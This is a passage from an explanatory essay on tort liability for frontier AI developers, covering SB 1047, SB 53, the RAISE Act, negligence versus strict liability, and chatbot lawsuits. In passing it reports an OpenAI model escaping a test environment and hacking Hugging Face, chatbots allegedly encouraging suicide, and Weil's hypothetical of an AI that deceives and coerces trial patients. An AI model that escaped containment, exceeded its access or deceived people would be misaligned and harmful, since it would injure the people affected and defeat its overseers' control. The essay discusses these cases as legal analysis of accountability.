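# A duty of reasonable care for frontier AI developers: the tort-law argument

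## What reasonable care means, and how SB 1047 would have required it

A duty of reasonable care for frontier AI developers is a proposed legal rule for companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It would require a company to take the precautions a reasonable developer would take against foreseeable severe harm, such as a biological attack that a model helped someone plan. A company that failed to do so could be held liable in court. The rule comes from tort law, which lets an injured person sue for compensation for a civil wrong. California's legislature passed a bill that included such a duty, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Legal scholars still disagree about whether this kind of duty is demanding enough, and many in the industry doubt that courts should set safety standards for AI.

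### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm that a person or company causes by failing to take reasonable care. Someone who sues for it, the plaintiff, has to prove four elements:

- Duty: the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards people whom its conduct put at risk.
- Breach: the defendant's conduct fell short of reasonable care.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was the kind of harm that made the conduct careless in the first place.
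- Injury: the plaintiff suffered actual harm, usually to body or property.

Suppose a developer releases a model without checking whether it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. A user makes one with the model's help, and people fall ill. The injury is clear, and a jury might well find that the developer breached its duty. Causation would be more contested, because the developer would argue that the user could have learned the same steps from textbooks and that the blame lies with a criminal's deliberate act. A plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and injury, so a developer is not liable for negligence if it took reasonable care or if its model hurt nobody.

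Duty is usually the easiest element to prove. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes "Restatements" that summarise the judge-made law of the American states. Under section 7 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts, a person "ordinarily has a duty to exercise reasonable care" when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Courts can make an exception for a whole class of cases, but they must give a reason of principle or policy. The rule does not depend on the technology involved.

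The best-known test for breach comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Under Hand's formula, omitting a precaution is negligent when its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss (B < P × L). Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so modern writers usually compare the burden with how much the precaution lowers the expected loss.

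Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on extra testing and safeguards that would cut the chance of its model contributing to a $5 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The expected loss would fall from $5 million to $1 million. Skipping the precautions would be negligent, because they cost less than the $4 million of expected harm they would prevent. If they cost $6 million, skipping them would be reasonable. But if both probabilities are really ten times lower, the same $2 million would reduce the expected loss by only $400,000, and a developer that declined to spend it would not be negligent. Nobody has frequency data on AI catastrophes, and a good part of any real trial would be a dispute over these probabilities.

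Strict liability and products liability work differently from a duty of reasonable care. Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm whether or not they were careful, and American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Products liability applies special rules to harm from defective products that a business has sold or distributed.

Even without new legislation, a developer whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes the section 7 duty, like anyone else. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, from the bill's supporters, describes developers as already liable in ordinary tort law for failing to take reasonable care. A statute of this kind therefore clarifies or extends an existing duty, and SB 1047 would have done both. It would have clarified the duty by listing evidence that bears on reasonable care, and extended it by letting the state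 sue before anyone was harmed, whereas an ordinary negligence claim requires an injury.

### The final text of SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Senator Scott Wiener introduced, would have applied to very few models. The final version defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

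The duties concerned "critical harm", which meant any of the following, if a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
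- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software, if the model itself made no material contribution. Both exclusions correspond to the causation element of negligence.

SB 1047 used the phrase "reasonable care" in several provisions. Before training a model, a developer had to take reasonable care to put in place appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of critical harm. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. The developer also had to take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm,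 back to the model. The clause on safety protocols referred to "the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that poses an unreasonable risk, as though the duty already existed, and on the ordinary reading of section 7 it largely did.

One provision instead barred developers from releasing a covered model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill did not define unreasonable risk. In negligence law, the phrase ordinarily means a risk not worth taking given the burden of avoiding it, which is again Hand's comparison. But a court could have read this provision as stricter than the others, because on its face a developer might violate it even after searching diligently for a danger and missing it.

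SB 1047 would have combined the duty of reasonable care with a good deal of prior regulation, meaning rules and checks that apply before any harm occurs. Its main requirement was that every developer adopt a written safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to set out protections that would satisfy the duty of care if they worked, a testing procedure, and the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. An outsider had to be able to check whether the developer was complying. Developers had to follow the protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of it, review it every year and publish it with redactions. They also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and to report any safety incident to California's Attorney General within 72 hours.

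If a case reached court, the judge or jury would have weighed four considerations in deciding whether the developer took reasonable care:

- the quality of its protocol;
- how faithfully it followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigour of its work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risks.

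All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive". A company could not have won simply by showing that its protocol was as good as its rivals', since the whole industry might be careless. Ordinary negligence law also treats industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof.

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking these safety duties. The bill created no new claim for victims, but it preserved their rights under other law, so an injured person could still have brought an ordinary negligence suit. Civil penalties were available only from 1 January 2026, and only where a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model at the $100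 million threshold, the caps were $10 million and $30 million, which is small beside the $500 million of damage that made a harm critical. Damages were a heavier threat than these penalties, because the Attorney General could seek both compensation and punitive damages, which are added to punish or deter. The Attorney General could also ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, without waiting for harm.

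Two further clauses were meant to stop developers from avoiding this liability. The first barred them from using contracts to waive it or shift it to customers. The second required courts to disregard the corporate structure of affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged that structure to avoid liability, and nobody could collect as a result.

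### How the wording changed

The version that Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024 took a different approach. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as the bill was then titled, required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A hazardous capability was, roughly, the ability to make one of the listed catastrophes significantly easier to cause. A developer that made the determination certified it under penalty of perjury and was exempt from the main duties that the bill imposed on other developers before training.

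By 5 June, the California Legislature's draft of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had turned the determination into an optional "limited duty exemption". To claim it, a developer no longer had to exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, but did have to "provide reasonable assurance" that there was none. The draft specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The standard was softer, but a developer still had to vouch for the limits of a model that did not yet exist. *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, listed amendments that abolished the exemption, so that the same duties would apply to every covered model. Reasonable assurance remained the standard for the safety protocol.

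On 23 July Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models and would have been regulated by the bill, told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as it stood. It objected mainly that the state could sue for large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if no harm had occurred, when nobody yet knew the best practices. Anthropic proposed "deterrence" instead, under which companies would have to publish a protocol and be honest about it but could decide its contents. If a protocol that fell short of best practices then materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone downstream had misused the model. Anthropic asked for a clause making the quality of the protocol a factor in whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care".

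In the letter, Anthropic also argued that the duty should cover misuse by third parties. It wrote that when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly do not hold the manufacturer responsible, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. Anthropic considered AI models different because a developer can in principle train them to refuse destructive requests. It concluded that those who train models "owe a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic downstream uses" and to take reasonable measures against them. This conclusion depends on how well such training works. Where a safeguard is effective and imposes little burden, the Hand formula also supports requiring it. Where safeguards are easy to remove, it is much less clear what reasonable care could require short of withholding the model.

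The August amendments followed a good part of this advice. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout and added the factors for judging care. They limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk. They also dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved some of its work to the Government Operations Agency. Calvin credited conversations with industry, academic and open-source groups, so Anthropic was not the only influence. He explained the new standard by noting that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers could not foresee every harm. A developer that tested thoroughly and was still surprised has a much better defence under reasonable care, because that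 standard concerns the developer's conduct rather than how the model turns out.

Anthropic (2024) wrote again on 21 August, this time in a letter to Newsom signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company placed the new bill about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and believed, though it was not certain, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". One benefit it named was that tying a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol would reward protocols that worked. Its remaining worries were mostly about enforcement before harm occurred. The Attorney General could still seek injunctions, and auditors would have to check compliance with every requirement, including the open-ended language about reasonable care. The worry about auditors is fair, since juries normally judge reasonableness after an accident, when they have the facts.

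### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill 32–1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August 2024, and the Senate agreed to it the next day. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the counts as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate.

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting mainly to its scope. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models could be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wrote that any framework should be based on empirical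 analysis of where AI capabilities are heading and should keep pace with the technology.

In his veto message, Newsom did not criticise the duty of reasonable care or mention negligence, liability or lawsuits. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and for "severe consequences for bad actors" that were clear and enforceable. His remark about stringent standards came closest to criticising the duty, but it applies better to the bill's fixed obligations (protocols, audits, a shutdown capability). Reasonable care varies with the risk, so a harmless use of a large model requires very little. Ordinary negligence law also has no size threshold, and in that respect it is closer to what Newsom wanted than the bill he vetoed.

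### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

A year later, on 29 September 2025, California enacted a narrower law by the same senator, SB 53. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

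SB 53 has no enforceable duty of care. The legislature wrote in its opening findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but findings impose no obligations. The penalties are for failing to publish or report, making misleading statements, and breaking one's own framework. Legislative staff noted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. A developer can therefore comply with the law by writing a weak framework and following it. Anthropic had warned in its August 2024 letter that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval.

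New York came closer to keeping the old standard. When Governor Kathy Hochul first signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, it prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk, as the law firm Orrick reported in *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). But Hochul had already agreed changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act into line with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the earlier article with one built around transparency and reporting. The bill's findings mention due care in almost the same words as California's, but the new article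 very probably creates no enforceable duty of care. New York kept a tighter 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) found in November 2026 that no California law set a substantive standard for a frontier model to meet before release. A newer statute, SB 813, revives one piece of SB 1047's drafting. It creates a voluntary audit system, and if someone later sues the company over harm from its AI, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. SB 53 leaves duties under other law unchanged. A Californian injured by a frontier model today would sue for negligence under much the same rules as in 2024, though the plaintiff's lawyers could now read the developer's published framework and ask whether the company had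 followed it.

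## The case for negligence as the main rule

Most legal scholars who have written about AI liability have rejected negligence as the main rule in favor of strict liability, products liability, or vicarious liability. Under vicarious liability, a company would answer for its AI system's wrongs much as an employer answers for an employee's. Most of these proposals predate today's general-purpose models, and many were written with self-driving cars or medical devices in mind. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that negligence suits the newer models better. A general-purpose model can teach, diagnose illness, write software and carry out plans on its own, so its developer can hurt people in many unrelated ways. Ramakrishnan doubts that a rule built for one kind of activity can cover them all, and prefers the general duty of reasonable care.

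Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, had also defended negligence, arguing that it makes courts examine the people who build and test AI systems, while most proposals look only at the technology.

### Coverage

Products liability depends on a sale or other commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan describes several ways in which a developer could cause great harm without either:

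- **Theft:** the developer stores a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) carelessly, and an insider steals them and uses the model to kill people.
- **Careless handover:** the developer gives a copy to an outside tester without checking the tester's security, and a malicious employee there misuses it.
- **Open release:** the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and the model induces a teenager to self-harm. If the developer had a commercial motive, a court might call this distribution. Otherwise it almost certainly would not.
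- **Internal use:** the developer puts a model to work inside the company, and the model harms people outside it.

In each case the victims could sue for negligence. A useful precedent on theft is *United States v. Stevens*, in which the Florida Supreme Court held in 2008 that whoever keeps anthrax owes a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing with it. Developers also already hand over weights. OpenAI staff, with armed guards, once carried a model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases.

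Internal use has also caused trouble. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Four advocacy groups have since sued OpenAI and four other developers. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for the groups, alleges that hundreds of agents escaped and that OpenAI took days to notice. The groups want an injunction under a California business statute, so their case will not test negligence law directly.

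The coverage argument is a good reason not to replace negligence with products liability, though a court could still apply both. It is a much weaker argument against strict liability in general, because a legislature could write a strict rule that also covered theft and internal use. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, makes the same criticism of products liability.

### Benefits the developer is not paid for

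Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability concerns externalised benefits, which are benefits to others that the firm is not paid for. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to compensate the wallet's owner, because the theft would not have happened without the lessons. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would refuse to hold the developer liable in such a case.

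Invented figures illustrate the problem with this result. Suppose the developer makes $1 million a year from the lessons. The students' skills are worth another $20 million to the rest of society, none of which the developer can charge for, and a few students steal $3 million. The lessons make society $18 million better off. But a developer that had to pay for every theft would lose $2 million a year, so it would stop offering the lessons. Under negligence, it would owe nothing as long as offering them was reasonable and it took worthwhile precautions, such as a $100,000 monitoring system that prevented $1 million of the thefts.

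The example depends on how much of the benefit the developer cannot charge for. If it could collect another $5 million from students and their employers, it could pay for all the thefts and still make a profit, and strict liability would do no damage. Ramakrishnan argues that general-purpose technologies are especially likely to produce benefits that nobody pays the maker for, comparing AI models with computers and the internet. That is plausible, but the share of the benefit that goes unpaid must vary widely between uses.

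His example of medicine doses shows how liability could affect the details of a model's behaviour. A developer has to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine, and it can adjust this through training and the written principles that guide it. Most people who ask have good reasons, but a few will use the answer to harm themselves. A developer that was liable every time this happened would have reason to make the model refuse far too often. If it were liable only when the decision to answer was unjustified, its interests would, at least in theory, match the public's.

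Two recent lawsuits allege that ChatGPT gave bad medical advice. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes a complaint about a woman who died after cutting her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. As far as the reports show, no court has made findings on either allegation. Ramakrishnan thinks it may be right to hold the developer liable without proof of fault if a chatbot plainly malfunctions, for instance by inventing facts. If it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, he would require proof of fault, because otherwise developers might withhold a valuable service.

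Ramakrishnan argues that in real markets, liability can drive out products that do far more good than harm, as it probably has with some vaccines. This is a response to the old argument that a business should close if it cannot pay for the harm it does. Strict liability might also lead developers to sell only to businesses and avoid the general public, which includes many people with mental illness.

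A better reply from supporters of strict liability is to deal with harms and benefits separately. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in 2018 that the right response in principle is to keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit others. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) applied this to AI, proposing grants, tax credits and prizes for the forms of AI development that produce such benefits. Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies, and Weil regards excusing developers from liability for some of the harm they cause as a further, badly targeted subsidy. He adds that where developers can make models much safer without making them much less useful, liability will mostly push them to do so.

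Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy does not change the incentive to suppress a particular ability. If the government gave the developer in the programming example a $10 million grant, the developer would still be $2 million better off keeping the grant and dropping the lessons. The subsidy would have to depend on offering the lessons or, for medicine doses, on giving certain answers in certain circumstances. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will enact such a scheme soon, or that officials would have the expertise to run it.

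This argument is convincing against broad subsidies, and even Weil's grants for beneficial "forms of AI development" would rarely be precise enough. But a court applying negligence needs much of the same information, because it also has to judge whether an ability was worth the risk. Negligence is more practical because a court judges one decision at a time, while an agency would have to price a huge number of abilities in advance.

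Weil and others have also proposed strict liability only for abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan finds this more plausible than a general rule, but he thinks it has a similar problem. A model that can find software flaws is useful both to attackers and to the people who fix those flaws. As such models become common, releasing another one might prevent more attacks than it enables. He would rather courts ask whether a release was justified than decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous.

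Ramakrishnan concedes that mistaken verdicts and legal costs could make developers too cautious under negligence as well. Judges can limit this by dismissing weak claims early, either because the defendant owed no duty or because no reasonable jury could find a breach. But a judge who dismisses claims too freely will leave deserving victims without compensation. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse "indefensible", but he does not settle how far their liability should extend.

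Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that a woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If the judge agrees that there was no duty, a jury will not consider how careful OpenAI was.

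### Extending the duty

Ramakrishnan admits that current negligence law has two gaps. The first is that courts seldom allow negligence claims for purely economic loss, or for emotional distress without physical harm. Choi explains that economic losses are hard to measure and can spread so widely that liability would have no clear limit, so judges often leave them to contract law. Exceptions include professional malpractice and some data breaches.

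Suppose a careless developer sells an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer, or its chatbot talks to a child in a highly sexual way and causes severe distress. Ramakrishnan believes neither victim could recover under existing negligence law, because the developer owed no duty to prevent that kind of injury. The victims could not sue the model either, since it is not a legal person.

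He would extend the developer's duty to cover these cases, requiring reasonable care not to release a model that does things that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did them. An intentional tort is a civil wrong committed on purpose, such as fraud or assault. This would still be negligence, not vicarious liability, because the customer would have to show that the developer had been careless, perhaps by skipping a test that would have revealed the agent's tendency to deceive.

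California's legislators had already compared models with human criminals in SB 1047's definition of critical harm. They did so again in SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct by a model, without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The comparison would be harder to apply in an ordinary lawsuit, because many of these wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, and a court would have to look for some equivalent in the model's behaviour. But the extension has a fairly clear limit, since it would not cover ordinary bad advice that cost someone money.

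The intrusion at Hugging Face shows why this gap matters even for the coverage argument. Breaking into a company's computers is a crime when a person does it, but the victim's losses may be mostly the cost of investigation and repairs. Negligence law covers harm from internal use in principle, but unless the duty is extended, a company in that position might recover little or nothing.

### The malfunction rule

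The second gap is the cost of proving breach. A plaintiff may have to obtain internal documents and hire technical experts to show what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of egregious behaviour could usually find enough evidence. But a plaintiff who faces an expensive and uncertain case may accept a smaller settlement or never sue.

The old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", lets a jury infer negligence from an accident alone if such accidents do not normally happen without it and the defendant controlled the cause. In the classic English case, *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street, and he did not have to show who had mishandled it.

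Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for AI models. If a chatbot urged a child to commit suicide, or confirmed a psychotic user's delusions and someone died as a result, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of breach. The jury could still find that the developer had taken reasonable care. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had. Ramakrishnan suggests that a court could identify a malfunction by asking whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, whether it violated clear public expectations of safety, or whether it went against the developer's intentions for the model.

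The weak point is the inference from malfunction to carelessness. Barrels rarely fall out of well-run warehouses, but nobody yet knows how to make a model fully reliable, and one that talks to hundreds of millions of people may sometimes behave terribly even if its developer tested it well. Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either neglected a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. This is persuasive when the behaviour persists through weeks of conversation or recurs with many users, but much less so for a single bad reply, so the milder version of the rule seems safer.

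Other scholars see a benefit in making plaintiffs prove breach, because the plaintiffs' investigations expose how companies handle risk, and bad publicity can deter a company more than damages do. Ramakrishnan takes the point seriously but thinks it unfair to impose the cost of proving breach on someone who very probably has a good claim. He also expects plaintiffs to keep investigating even if they don't have to prove breach, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages.

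### The first lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and that its characters had held sexual conversations with him. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed. A judge must treat the plaintiff's allegations as true at that stage, so Conway made no findings about what caused Setzer's death or whether anyone was careless.

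Conway found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care. In her view, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public, and they were in a position to control that risk. This is the ordinary duty Ramakrishnan relies on. The defendants did not have custody of the boy, and Conway was not persuaded that they had a special relationship with him. She also treated the app as a product, but only for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

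The case gives limited support to an extended duty. Garcia did not need one for her main claim, because her son had died. Futurism reported that Conway dismissed a separate claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which is difficult to prove when the person who suffered the distress is dead. Another claim, closer to Ramakrishnan's idea, was that the defendants were negligent because they had violated a Florida criminal law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16. Conway let this claim continue, but mainly because neither side had properly argued whether the conversations met the statute's definition.

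The court also did not have to decide how Garcia could prove breach. Sexual conversations with a 14-year-old would easily fit Ramakrishnan's definition of a malfunction, since an adult who held them could be committing a crime. The last messages before the boy's death are harder to classify. He wrote about coming "home" to the character, and it encouraged him in the same terms. Jurors might disagree about whether that was an egregious malfunction, and they would still have to decide whether it caused his death.

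Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four related suits before a jury considered it. After the ruling, Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this might give plaintiffs "false hope".

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, concerns Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after allegedly receiving encouragement from ChatGPT. To show breach, his estate alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled staff who wanted more time. These allegations support Ramakrishnan's view that plaintiffs will look for evidence of carelessness even when a malfunction seems obvious. A plaintiff suing a less closely watched company might find much less evidence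 of this kind.

In its answer that November, OpenAI alleged that Raine had a pre-existing mental illness. That allegation concerns causation, and the malfunction rule would not help his estate answer it. The rule would matter if OpenAI also argued that it had taken reasonable steps to protect users. Under the rule's milder version, the estate could reach a jury by showing how ChatGPT behaved, but the jury could still accept OpenAI's defence. Under the stronger version, OpenAI would have to prove that its steps were reasonable.

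Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October alone. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. Iowa's also sued over the company's testing of autonomous agents. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) and its co-counsel filed four of the private suits. The group described three of them as negligence cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The California courts have combined many of the earlier private suits into one coordinated proceeding. None of the chatbot cases against OpenAI appears to have reached a jury verdict by late 2026.

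## The case for strict liability and punitive damages

The families suing OpenAI can name precautions the company allegedly skipped, such as the safety testing described in the Raine complaint. Gabriel Weil worries more about harms that no known precaution would have prevented. If a developer ran every available test and installed every available safeguard, but its model still did something terrible that nobody expected, the victims would have no breach to prove.

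In the 2024 AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil pointed out that a plaintiff has to identify a specific step that would have prevented the injury, which is hard when even the leading companies do not know how to build safe systems. He expects some claims to succeed, such as those against a developer that omits a safeguard its rivals use, but he doubts that these would reduce the overall risk much. In his July 2026 manuscript *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, which Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" when failures result from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent".

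Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* summarises his remedy, which combines strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages. The full article, now called *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due to appear in the Oregon Law Review in 2027.

### Frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development with blasting and keeping a pet tiger, which already attract strict liability. Under the Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Weil thinks that training and deploying models with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals could meet this test. In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) also argues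 for strict liability, partly because AI developers admit they do not know what their technology can do.

Weil considers this a modest extension of existing law but does not expect courts to make it until they take the risks of AI more seriously. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, so a gun shop is not strictly liable for a shooting. That comparison is weaker when a model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer is still carrying on the activity when the harm occurs. Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon.

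A legislature could avoid both problems by writing its own rule. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), which Weil endorsed, would have made developers of large models strictly liable, with exceptions, for injuries to people who were not using the model. A developer would not have been liable if the user had caused the harm deliberately or carelessly, or if the model had met the standard of care that applies to a human doing the same task. The bill would therefore not have helped the victims of a terrorist who used a model. A Senate committee recommended holding the companion bill for further study (FastDemocracy, *SB 358*, 2025).

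The following February, four representatives introduced another liability bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026). Gilrein (2026), testifying for the trade group TechNet, objected that liability without regard to care "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". But a developer that can pay its damages still has that incentive, because it saves money whenever it can prevent an injury for less than the injury would cost.

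The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill that would cover misuse as well and let victims sue directly. It would apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and only to catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers that publish a model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving that model or versions derived from it.

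### Insurance that grows with capability

Strict liability has little effect on a company that cannot pay, or on one whose leaders think a catastrophe is far-fetched. Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, as predicted before training and measured before deployment. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the amount of cover. The developer could go ahead only if an insurer, which is cautious by profession and would have its own money at risk, sold it a policy it could afford.

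Courts cannot impose such a requirement, so it would need legislation. It would also need a much larger insurance market. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a $10 billion policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) likewise recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, and larger punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure.

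### Punitive damages for uninsurable risk

Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer long before it had compensated the victims' families. Weil wants developers to pay for such risks in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal those risks.

He imagines an AI system that is running a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces patients into taking part, and some become seriously ill. The developer was lucky, in a sense, because a system willing to do this might have done something far worse. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for turning that risk into an award. With invented figures, it works like this:

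1. The jury estimates the uninsurable risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at the time of release. Suppose there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $1 billion.
2. It estimates the smaller harms that courts can compensate. Suppose these come to $100 million, of which $50 million is injury to deceived patients. The other $50 million is injury from wrong doses, which the system gave because of ordinary arithmetic mistakes.
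3. It asks whether preventing each smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Suppose that measures which halved the deception would also halve the risk of catastrophe, while better arithmetic would not affect that risk at all.
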